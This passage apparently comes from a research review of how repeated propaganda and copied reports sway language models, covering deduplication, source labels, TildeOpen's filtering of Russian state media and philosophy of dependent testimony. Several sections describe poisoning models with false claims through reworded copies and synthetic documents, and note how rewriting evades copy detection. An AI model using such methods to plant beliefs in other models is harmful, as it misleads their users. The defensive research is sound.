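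More copies did not always lead a model to accept more false claims. With ten reprints, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%, fewer than with three. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three reprints came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and phi4 accepted fewer claims when identical reports appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News than when the outlets were invented. That is sensible, since three rival organisations would not normally publish the same sentences.

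The note described all the reports as reprints of one wire story. Reprints add no evidence, so each model should have trusted them about as much as a single report. None of the four did. The note hardly changed the answers of Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 79% of the false claims with three reprints and 20% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including the true ones, although it had accepted 64% of the false ones after a single report with no note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so every time, which is a reasonable response to one unverified report.

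An incorrect note about sources can do harm. When the researchers falsely labelled three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. But a false note that three reprints were independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance.

### Showing a model one report per chain

Because notes worked so unevenly, Metales and colleagues tried removing the copies instead. They grouped linked reports into chains and gave a model only the earliest report from each. They tested this in a simulated news stream, where one model judged each claim and a small student model trained on the claims the judge accepted. About 30% of the claims were lies, and a typical attack consisted of one false report and ten copies.

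Across four judges, showing only one report per chain reduced the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of true claims accepted by at most 4.2 points. Requiring three reports before accepting a claim worked much worse. That rule let in every copied lie, and it let in only a quarter of the true claims because many true stories appear in just one place.

In the first simulation, three language models rewrote 200 articles in new words, and the defence, a program that looked for shared wording, did not link any rewrite to its original. The researchers therefore added a second test, which measures what share of a report's names, dates, numbers and quotations are missing from an earlier report on the same subject. If fewer than 40% are new, the test treats the later report as a copy. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent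 reports.

In the final experiment, the researchers ran both tests on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted the claims. The table shows the share of lies that each judge accepted.

| Kind of lie | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
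| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2, which had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well. The figures for reprints are too favourable because the researchers had used the same wording test to find those reprints. The figures for reworded copies don't have this problem.

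The second test caught machine rewrites, but it recognised only 17% of the cases in which journalists had reworked the same agency story, press release or interview. A journalist usually adds a name or a figure, which makes the article look like new reporting. This weakness matters a great deal for campaign text, because most of the campaigns that historians have traced spread through writers who reworked material in this way.

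The defence also did nothing against collusion, in which separate outlets agree on a false claim without copying each other's text. A government could produce this pattern by giving several newspapers the same instructions and letting each write its own story. To detect it, a developer would need information from outside the articles, such as who owns the newspapers.

### When repetition outweighs a trusted source

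Repetition might sway a model less if the repeated claim were attributed to a poor source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of sources on 13 open models. They gave each model two tables that described the same fictional person, place or product but disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. They named a source for each table and measured how much the names changed the model's answer. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

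Repetition reversed this preference, and all 13 models favoured the social media user's table when the researchers printed it twice and the government's table once. The average shift was 30 percentage points when the second copy came from the same user and 34 when it came from another user. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the average shift was only 6 points. The models were mostly responding to repeated text and gave little weight to an additional source. Bayes' rule requires the opposite, because only the additional source could add evidence.

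The researchers told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect but in most cases did not restore the original order of preference.

Training a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, worked better. The researchers trained the copy to give the same probabilities for a prompt with a repeated table as the original model gave without the repetition, and to keep its other answers close to the original's. Combined with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% in a comparison between government sources and no source, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The method also worked on kinds of source absent from the training examples.

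This is a promising repair, although the researchers tested it on only one small model, using tables instead of ordinary prose. It would not help against a campaign run by the government, because the repaired model goes back to favouring government sources. Schuster and colleagues warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that no single ranking of sources is right in every context. The repeated tables were identical, so the experiment doesn't show whether the repaired model would still respond properly to several independent reports.

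### Knowing that two papers share a trial

Medical research has this problem too, because one clinical trial can produce several papers. A later paper may analyse a new group of patients or a longer period without adding a second trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take this into account.

One of their cases concerned erenumab, a drug that prevents migraines. GPT-5.5 first read a report of a trial called STRIVE, then had to say which of two other papers came from an independent trial. One was a later analysis of STRIVE, and the other reported a separate trial called ARISE. The model chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when the researchers gave it the later STRIVE paper in a separate conversation and asked it to assess the combined evidence, it marked the paper as independent support in all five attempts. It made the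 same mistake every time in two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease, although it could identify the independent trials there too.

In 45 control tests that added either a word-for-word repeat or nothing relevant, GPT-5.5 never counted the addition as new evidence. It made that mistake only when the second paper had its own title and findings. An organisation that wanted to exaggerate its evidence would therefore gain more from publishing several papers on one trial than from reprinting one paper.

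The researchers then told the models to combine the evidence by trial and gave them the trial numbers. In two further cases, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four out of five attempts to none, and it still gave proper weight to papers from independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the mistake every time.

These results rest on very few medical cases, and repeating the same question five times does not add new ones. The model also couldn't see its earlier answer when it assessed the evidence, so the study doesn't show that it ignored something it had just worked out. But *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports a similar gap within models. On one type of logic problem, models adopted suggested answers 93% to 100% of the time, even though they correctly rejected such answers when asked to check them.

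Newer models can account for dependence between reports almost perfectly when the prompt states it. Shao and colleagues gave four commercial models 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each produced three reports. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another, so each puzzle had an exact answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two puzzles. In a related test, they responded almost identically to an exact copy and a paraphrase, neither of which adds evidence.

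When three reports from one source were effectively copies, Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave them the weight of about 2.9 reports rather than one. GPT-6 Luna instead tended to stay too close to the prior probability, whatever the reports said.

The researchers also tested an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. It helped Haiku when the later reports were copies, but it harmed Opus and Sol when reports from the same source had independent errors, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence. The rule is therefore too crude for a model that can already weigh partial dependence. It may still suit a model that overcounts, if most of the reports it reads are copies.

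The puzzles gave Opus and Sol the levels of dependence, which web pages usually leave out. The models did not have to work out, for example, that a forestry agency's advice came from a review that a manufacturer had helped to write. Their results show that arithmetic errors are not necessarily the main obstacle for a leading model.

### Evidence in a prompt and learning in pretraining

All these tests of models' judgement put the reports in a prompt, where a model can compare them and use a note about where they came from. Pretraining has no step for comparing reports or considering their origin, so a paraphrase of an earlier passage adjusts the model's weights again whether or not its author checked the claim. A model that discounts reprints in a prompt could therefore still have learned a propaganda campaign's claim from thousands of reworded copies that deduplication missed.

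Metales and colleagues' simulated news stream comes closest to joining the two, because the student model learned the accepted claims in its weights. In the test with real articles, with phi4 as the judge, the student learned 82% of the copied lies about invented people. Showing one report per chain reduced this to 16%. This suggests that developers could filter out copies before training instead of relying on a model to discount them later.

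In the same project, a student that trained on every report learned 86% of these lies, while one that trained on each claim only when it first appeared learned 83%. Extra copies seem to have made little difference once the student had accepted a lie. But the student also trained again on claims it had already accepted, so even a lie reported only once could appear several times in its training. The number of copies matters much more in ordinary pretraining, where a rare claim may appear only once among trillions of words.

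A campaign can also influence the same answer twice, first through pretraining and then through a web search. Suppose a model has learned the carrot story from wartime publicity and its later copies, and then retrieves three pages that descend from the same publicity. The pages seem to confirm what the model has already learned, but they add no independent evidence. Kawada and Kellis found that models accept a wrong answer from outside more readily when it is a mistake they were already likely to make. Their tests covered subjects such as arithmetic, physics and genetics, not propaganda, but a retrieved myth that a model has already learned is the same kind of mistake. Showing the model only one of the three pages would remove the repetition within the prompt, but not the overlap with pretraining.

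## Labelling sources and filtering text during training

A developer who wants to limit propaganda's influence on pretraining can label each text with its source, or can remove some texts, give them less weight or rewrite them. Researchers have tested source labels mainly as a way to make training more efficient. A Latvian company has filtered Russian propaganda out of a training corpus, but it did not measure whether this changed the model's answers.

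### Web addresses in front of documents

Common Crawl records the address of every page it saves, and developers normally discard the address before training. In metadata conditioning, they keep it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document follows a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The training program scores the model only on the document, so the model uses the address but does not learn to predict it. For the last 10%, the documents come without addresses, because users' questions will too. A model trained without this final phase averaged 50.3% on ten tests that included no addresses, compared with 55.7% for a standard model.

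With the final phase included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% after training on 160 billion tokens. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. The researchers found gains in models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, though they ran each experiment only once.

Of the ten tests, the closest to propaganda was *TruthfulQA*, which covers popular misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%, but a standard model trained on the extra 80 billion tokens reached 37.8%. Adding addresses therefore helped about as much as training on more text.

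The average was still 56.7% when the researchers replaced each site's address with a meaningless string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", so the model did not have to recognise the sites. The benefit apparently came from marking which documents came from the same site. This is mildly encouraging, because a developer could group texts by origin without first deciding which origins deserve trust.

Users can also steer the finished model by putting a web address in the prompt. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic. Invented addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com also worked. If a model responds to a site it has never seen because the name sounds right, a propaganda site could presumably benefit from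 choosing a reassuring name.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of a similar size with full web addresses. After 60 billion tokens, these matched a standard model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without examples, the two kinds of model scored almost the same (46.9% and 46.7%). Their own run of MeCo did not beat standard training, possibly because they used different training text and test software.

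In the same study, labels for a page's topic or educational quality did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that quality scores did speed it up if they were at least ten times finer. These finer scores worked about as well as web addresses, and using both together did not speed up training further. A simple label such as "state-controlled" might therefore be too coarse to speed up training. It could still be useful against propaganda, but these studies did not test that.

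### When labels make a model worse

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation for the trouble with short prompts, based on experiments with artificial languages. A program generated strings of symbols from grammars with five levels. At each level it chose one of two sets of rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. Labels showed which rules the program had chosen at one, three or all five levels. About half of the training strings had labels, and the rest had blank placeholders.

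The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of new strings, without labels, and counted how often the completed string was grammatical.

| Levels labelled in training | Prompt of 5 symbols | Prompt of 10 symbols | Prompt of 25 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Detailed labels greatly worsened the models' performance on the shortest of these prompts, while moderately detailed labels helped a little on longer ones. After a short prompt, linear probes found almost no information about which grammar was in use in the internal activity of the models trained with three or five labels. This suggests that these models had not learned to identify the grammar from the first few symbols, as the model trained without labels had, because the label had often identified it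 for them during training.

Many questions to an assistant are short and have no source label. A model trained with detailed labels might therefore become worse at recognising, from the wording alone, that a question repeats a campaign's slogan. This is only an analogy, since real sentences contain far more clues than strings of symbols. MeCo's unlabelled final phase may also limit this effect.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

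Labels would help more if a model learned to give some sources more weight than others. Two early experiments suggest this can happen. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no outlet and matched one outlet's version or the other's. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20.

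The model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when the unattributed text always agreed with TechNews, 92% when the text agreed in 75% of cases, and 60% when it favoured neither outlet. The task was easy because the model only had to recall a description. Early attempts to make the model also act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions were inconclusive.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, used two random strings as labels. They first trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about those names. Each statement began with one of the two strings. Statements with the first string always matched the answers, and statements with the second never did.

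In a second stage, the model read new statements with both strings, but without questions or answers. It later did better on questions about the new names if their statements had carried the reliable string, so the first stage had changed how much the model learned from each source. The effect was small but held up across 20 runs, and it was larger in larger models. On a more direct test, however, the model learned more from statements with a string it had never seen before than from those with the reliable one, and this result remains unexplained.

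A larger, more recent test by Slocum and colleagues is less encouraging. They rewrote their invented documents to change how credible they looked. One version attributed the false claims to well-known people and institutions, another attributed them to fictional ones, and a third removed all such names. The three versions produced equal belief in the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents vaguer. Whether the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another mattered much more than how credible they looked.

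These findings are compatible. In the two early experiments, the training text repeatedly showed which source was right, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only the names and the style. A model may therefore learn trust from a source's record more easily than from its reputation. But in both early experiments, a source's record was its agreement with other training text, so a campaign that supplies much of the text on a subject can give its own outlets a good record.

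### Naming the better source is easier than relying on it

Source labels can also appear in a model's prompt, as they do when it searches the web. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models use such labels sensibly. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then had a model write about each one in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan, a fan fiction site and unsigned conspiracy texts. They gave each document a matching web address. In one example, a *Britannica* article gave an agency's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story recalled it as $9.5 billion.

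The test has three tasks. In the first, the model sees 15 irrelevant documents and one untrustworthy document that answers the question, and should decline to answer. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed nearly always, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that were not clearly trustworthy. In the second task, a trustworthy source and an untrustworthy one disagree. Models did much better on this task, especially those that reason before answering. In the third, the model has to write a factual summary that leaves out anything from the untrustworthy source, and again the reasoning models did best.

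All the models could rank the sources correctly when asked, but they did not act on the ranking consistently. Their performance also fell on 413 pairs of real news articles, in which the reliable and unreliable articles were written in similar styles. These pairs are closer to the problem of state media, which mostly look like ordinary news. The best models in the test, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the most capable models.

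Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in 13 models, including GPT-5. They asked each model questions with numerical answers, told it that a real news site had given a different figure, and measured how far its answer moved. Reliable sites moved the answers barely more than unreliable ones. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. This matters for propaganda because a big state news site is popular whether or not it is reliable. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards the correct answer but no better at weighing sources. Asking a model to rate the source first helped somewhat.

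An explicit warning may not be enough either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of hints in multiple-choice questions, two models moved towards a source's answer even when the prompt described the source as right 0% of the time. An answer from such a source must be wrong, so both models should have moved away from it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) reports more sensible responses from other models. When the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, a Gemma model went from following 1.3% of wrong hints to following 58.6%, and a Claude model went from 2.6% to 20.3%. A developer who labelled a page "unreliable source" would therefore have to check how each model reacts.

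### Models that cite their training documents

Source-aware training tries to make a model name the training document behind an answer it gives from memory. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) first trained a model to connect each document's identifier with its facts, then to give the identifier when asked for a source. On synthetic data, the citations were accurate and the model's general ability to predict text hardly suffered. The method depended on extra training data that presented the documents in varied forms.

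*Cite Pretrain* (2025) used more realistic text, including Wikipedia articles, Common Crawl pages and scientific papers. It identified documents by title because models memorised titles better than numbers.

Neither project tested propaganda, but citations would make answers from a model's memory easier to check. If an assistant repeated the carrot claim and cited a lifestyle blog, the reader could look at the blog. But thousands of pages contain the same claim, so the model could instead cite a respectable page that copied it, such as a newspaper's health column, and the reader would be more convinced.

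### Copies carry the copier's address

A web address records where a crawler found a text, which is often not where it was first published. Only about 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated media came from known government or news sites. Labels and filters based on addresses would miss most of the rest.

In the earlier example of the carrot myth, 900 of 1,000 passages answer "yes", so the model gives that answer a probability of 90%. Suppose 800 of the "yes" passages derive from wartime publicity, and 96 of those (12%) are on government or newspaper sites. If a developer deletes those 96, 804 of the remaining 904 passages still answer "yes", and the probability falls only to 89%. If the developer could find and delete all 800, 100 passages would remain for each answer, and the probability would fall to 50%.

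Labelling all 800 correctly would not solve the problem by itself. The model would learn to give "yes" a probability of 100% after the label "Ministry of Food" and 50% after any other label. But a user's question has no label, so the model has to average over the text it might be continuing:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The answer is 90% again. This fits Higuchi and colleagues' results with artificial languages, where labels improved the models' average predictions only if the test text had labels too. To benefit from the labels, the developer would have to put a label for independent sources before every question, or leave the ministry's text out of the final unlabelled phase. The studies of metadata conditioning did not test either method on propaganda.

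Labelling text with its original source would also take much more work than labelling it with its web address, which the crawl already records. The developer would need a dated archive of the campaign's own texts. Such an archive exists for Chinese scripted news because earlier researchers had traced the scripts. For the AIDS story, historians had to find KGB telegrams in a Bulgarian archive.

A program would also have to match passages rather than whole pages, since most of the Chinese matches shared only some of their text with the official version. It would have to recognise rewording too, and the test that Metales and colleagues built for this missed most of the stories that journalists had reworked. Even a perfect match can fail to identify the sponsor. Matching the wording would link a forestry agency's web page to the glyphosate review and its three named scientists, but it took a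 lawsuit to show Monsanto's part in writing the review.

The most accurate source label would include any doubt about a text's origin, such as "first known publisher: Ministry of Food; probable copy". Developers would also have to update the label when new evidence appeared. They can correct a database in minutes, but a model already trained on the old label needs more training.

### How TildeOpen filtered Russian state media

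TildeOpen is an open model with 30 billion parameters that supports 34 European languages, including Russian. It was developed by the Latvian company Tilde. Its technical report, *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), describes two filters against Russian state propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one had used such an approach in training a language model before.

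The first filter removes whole websites, in every language, if they appear on public or custom blacklists of disinformation sites or are restricted under European Union law. Since March 2022 the EU has banned the broadcast and distribution of several Russian state-controlled outlets, and Latvia's media regulator has added more sites. The filter also covers the Pravda network. Bergmanis and colleagues describe compliance with these restrictions as a legal duty rather than an editorial choice. That is a strong reason to exclude the sites, but the ban they describe concerns broadcasting and distribution, and it may not forbid training on old copies.

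After this step, the team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strongly anti-Western text in the Russian data, so they added a second filter for Russian only. A program sorted the documents into 200 groups by which words tended to appear together, and the team removed the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. These groups made up about 5% of the Russian documents.

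The team's justification rests on Russian law. Since March 2022, Russians who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and the state has widened its ban on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Russian pages on these topics are therefore likely to present one view because the alternatives are illegal, not because most writers agree. This is a good argument, and it also applies to pages that a list of websites would miss, such as the blog of a private citizen who repeats the official line or leaves out everything else for fear of arrest.

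But a topic filter removes text by subject, whatever the writer's opinion, so it would remove an anti-war essay from 2014, a historian's account of Stalin's purges and an advice page for gay teenagers along with the propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues admit that such heavy filtering may lose social and cultural nuance, such as that found in forums.

It is also unknown whether the filter worked, because the team did not test the model for political bias. They warn that its output may still reflect Russian propaganda. They explain that training took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, which ruled out comparison runs, and that standard bias tests don't exist for most of their languages. Both points are fair, but a smaller test could have answered the main question. The team could have trained one copy of the finished model further on the removed 5%, trained another on the same amount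 of Russian text about other subjects, and then asked both about Ukraine. Waight and colleagues used a similar method to measure the effect of Chinese scripts.

### Removing copies, changing weights and adding sources

Removing duplicates lets a developer reduce a campaign's influence without judging its content. TildeOpen's program treats a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have appeared before. It misses a press release that a journalist has mostly rewritten, and it misses all translations because it handles each language separately. The team found one Estonian medical text three times in the Estonian data and twice more in collections of translations, with further versions in other languages. The English data was too large for the program, so the team relied on whatever duplicate removal its suppliers had already done.

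Models often learn most from the copies that filtering misses. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on short descriptions of chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, using 300 identical copies of each description. When asked to respond as one of these chatbots, the model did so correctly at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it succeeded 17% of the time.

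Removing exact copies can still make a difference. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on a smaller set of varied documents, it adopted plausible false claims about as well as it did with 40,000 different documents. With no repeats, the models typically needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to start adopting a false claim. Deduplication could therefore remove much of the effect of a campaign that has produced 2,000 versions and had each one copied 20 times. These documents made up half of the training text, so the exact numbers don't apply to a web corpus.

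Reweighting is a milder alternative to deletion. If a developer gives each passage from a campaign a weight *w*, the share of text that supports its claim becomes

(*wC* + *A*)/(*wC* + *A* + *D*)

where *C* is the number of campaign passages, *A* the number of other passages that agree with them and *D* the number that disagree. In the carrot example, *C* is 800 and *A* and *D* are both 100. With a weight of 0.1, the share falls from 90% to 64%. With a weight of 1/800, which counts the whole campaign as one passage, it falls to just over 50%. The model still reads the campaign's text now and then, so it can learn what the campaign claimed.

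Developers already change how heavily they weight training data for other reasons. To improve the model's command of its languages, TildeOpen's team repeated text in scarce languages up to about 2.4 times, and near the end of training they used roughly equal amounts of text in each language. Any propaganda in the Latvian data is repeated along with the rest.

Adding contrary sources raises *D* instead. In the carrot example, bringing the share down to 50% would take 800 more passages that answer "no". Some could come from fact-checks, and for languages whose media are censored, a developer could translate reporting from abroad. This keeps all the existing text, but if the official claim is correct, such as an accurate vaccination schedule, adding text that disputes it would make the model worse.

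Of these remedies, only removing copies has been tested on anything like propaganda. When Metales and colleagues showed a judge one report per chain in their simulated news stream, the student model learned far fewer copied lies. But those lies were about invented people and had not been retold for decades.

### Rewriting the whole corpus

Elon Musk, the head of xAI, proposed a more radical remedy in June 2025. He wrote on X that the company would use its Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", add missing information, delete errors and then retrain on the result. That October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and that initially adapted many of its articles from Wikipedia. Grokipedia shows that a company can produce reference text on this scale, but not whether a model trained on rewritten text repeats less propaganda.

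The model that does the rewriting learned from the uncorrected corpus, so it will tend to keep the false claims it learned there. In the test by Graf and colleagues, most of the planted claims survived rewriting. Rewriting also removes the odd phrases and shared mistakes that let researchers trace a text to its source.

Using one model to rewrite every account of an event creates a further risk. Any mistake the model makes consistently will appear in every version, replacing the scattered errors of the originals with one they all share. The political opinions of whoever instructs the model would spread in the same way.

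### What filtering costs

A model trained without any propaganda will be worse at recognising it. Historians, teachers and fact-checkers need a model that can explain what the KGB claimed about Fort Detrick and why it was false, but a filter that removes documents on the subject also removes the rebuttals. Filtering could also make web search riskier, because a model that wasn't trained on the story might first encounter it on a page that presents it as news. Labels and lower weights avoid most of this loss, so they are preferable where they work.

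Deleting text is most harmful for languages that have little of it. After filtering, TildeOpen's team had 397 billion tokens of English and 77.5 billion of Russian, but only 9.8 billion of Latvian and 0.5 billion of Maltese. Counts of state media in the WorldStateMedia dataset suggest that deleting every page from a state-controlled outlet would remove about 10% of all Uyghur pages. Much of the remaining text might still be censored.

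Filtering also gives power to whoever draws up the list. TildeOpen's list comes partly from the Council of the European Union and national regulators, and a court has reviewed and upheld the Council's ban. A developer in Russia could run the same program with the Russian government's list of banned media and describe that as a legal obligation too.

Bergmanis and colleagues have an answer to this, because their topic filter depends on whether the law punishes one side of an argument, not on which side is right. Anyone could apply that rule to any country, including their own. But the team applied it only to Russian, reasoning that writers in the model's other languages can express a range of views. That is debatable for Serbian, one of the languages the team most wanted to support. By WorldStateMedia's count, government-controlled outlets supply nearly 7% of web pages in Serbian written in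 Latin script. Serbian writers may be freer to disagree than Russian ones, but the model is still trained on a lot of government-controlled text.

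## Should a model ask why a claim is common?

Filters and labels change the training text, but they miss a good deal of campaign text. A developer could also change how the model answers. Before repeating a common claim, the model could assess why so many pages make it, and give their number less weight if the likely reason is unrelated to whether the claim is true. Philosophers disagree about when people should reason this way, and their arguments apply fairly directly to models.

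### Followers who only repeat their leader

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between two experts and can't judge their arguments. He argues that having more supporters doesn't always make an expert more credible, and gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once the novice has taken the guru's opinion into account, the followers' agreement adds no evidence, even though each follower is exactly as accurate as the guru.

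The followers needn't be completely slavish. Suppose that one of them accepts only 40% of what the guru says. If he is as likely to accept a false claim as a true one, his agreement is still worthless, and Goldman calls him a "non-discriminating reflector". His opinion counts only if

*P*(he agrees | the guru is right) > *P*(he agrees | the guru is wrong)

He can meet this condition by gathering his own evidence, or by going through the guru's reasons and looking for objections that the guru missed.

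Often the novice doesn't know whether the supporters are independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume independence until they have a reason not to, which would let the novice judge by the number of supporters. Goldman rejects this because people who work in the same field have often learned from the same person. His caution seems even more appropriate for web pages, whose writers copy freely. Goldman's view also means that a small group can outweigh a large one. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not think a novice had any more reason to believe them.

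Goldman's argument resembles what philosophers call debunking, which means undermining a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"*, a study of how people react to such explanations, describes a version by the philosopher Nichols, who rejects a belief as unjustified if it came from a defective process, such as wishful thinking. The study also mentions a newspaper headline that dismissed a woman's belief in God as "just a chemical reaction". That explanation shouldn't debunk anything, because true beliefs involve brain chemistry too. Tracing a belief to a propaganda campaign is a better candidate for debunking it, if the sponsor would have spread the claim whether or not it was true.

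### What followers can add

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defence of giving weight to how many people hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain in detail his example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record believe her, their trust is evidence that she is good at her job. These people may be good at judging forecasters even if they can't predict the weather well themselves.

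Some made-up numbers show how much this can add. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a newcomer thinks the local forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). When she forecasts rain, he should put the probability of rain at 70%. Then he learns that a neighbour who knows her record, but hasn't looked at the sky, believes the forecast. If the neighbour would believe 80% of good forecasters and 20% of useless ones, the chance that she is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of rain rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.

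More neighbours who had each checked her record would raise the figure further, but never above 90%, because even a good forecaster is wrong one day in ten. Neighbours who had copied the first one's trust would leave it at 82%. Similarly, wartime newspapers may have had good reasons to trust the Ministry of Food, and their trust is some evidence for the carrot claim. But it can't make the claim more credible than the ministry was about carrots, which it badly wanted people to eat.

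Jennifer Lackey goes further and argues that no general principle about dependent beliefs is needed. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates her argument with three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth another, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad first checks Beth's answer, his agreement clearly adds evidence for it. Suppose Beth gets 10 of 12 answers right, and Chad corrects one of her two mistakes and changes nothing else. They then agree on 11 answers, of which 10 are right, so an answer they share is about 91% likely to be right, compared with 83% for Beth's answer alone. Chad's agreement can also add evidence if he only checked that Beth was reliable to copy. Lackey accepts that it adds none if he copied blindly, but she attributes this to his irrationality.

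Barnett replies with an example in which everyone is rational. Millions of people, without copying one another, judge the sex of chickens by the way the birds strut. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies it. If they all say that a particular chicken is male, the probability that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one person had said so. The other opinions add no evidence because anyone who knew the first could have predicted them.

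Predictability also explains Lackey's case of Chad, the student who copies from Beth after checking that she is reliable. Learning that Chad found her reliable adds evidence. It would add just as much if he had fallen ill and missed the exam, so his copying adds none.

This seems the most useful of these accounts for web text because it doesn't depend on finding out who copied whom. A thousand bloggers might each reason that, because eyes need vitamin A and the body makes it from carrots, eating more carrots improves night vision. They would agree as predictably as the chicken experts, without any ministry having to persuade them. A model that checked only who had promoted the claim would miss this. It would do better to check whether the claim would be as common even if it were false.

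Imperfect copying can look like independence. In another of Barnett's examples, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can predict his answers with certainty, but they add no information about the problem beyond what Beth's provide. Some of the differences between retellings of a press release are probably like this. One writer may say that carrots help a lot and another that they help a little, though neither has looked into it.

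Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence, which are making up one's own mind and having a different perspective. He argues that both make a mistaken consensus less likely because they widen the range of criticism. The carrot bloggers have made up their own minds but share a perspective. Agreement among an eye doctor, a nutritionist and someone who had set out to disprove the claim would be much stronger evidence.

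### A suspicious origin doesn't make a claim false

Rejecting a claim just because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. The Ministry of Food had a surplus of carrots to get rid of, but that isn't evidence about the human eye. Learning that a campaign promoted a claim should normally cancel only the support the claim got from being popular.

A claim's origin can count a little against it if the sponsor tends to promote false claims or hide bad news. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of the gap may be innocent, for example if companies mainly paid for trials of drugs that already looked promising. But the gap is large enough to justify giving less weight to a company's favourable results and more weight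 to its unfavourable ones.

The reason a claim is common matters less when a model can check the claim itself. Goldman's novice has to look at the experts' interests and supporters because he can't follow their technical arguments. A leading model can often follow them. It can check a mathematical proof, so it doesn't need to ask why people accept the theorem. But it can't rerun a clinical trial or interview a wartime official. In those cases it has to rely on other people's reports, so how those people came to their views matters more.

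### What could go wrong

The most obvious practical problem is that a model may not have learned where a claim came from and may invent an origin. Even a popular origin story can be unreliable. For example, if asked why so many people believe carrots improve night vision, a model might well repeat the unproven story that Britain spread the claim to hide its use of radar from the Germans.

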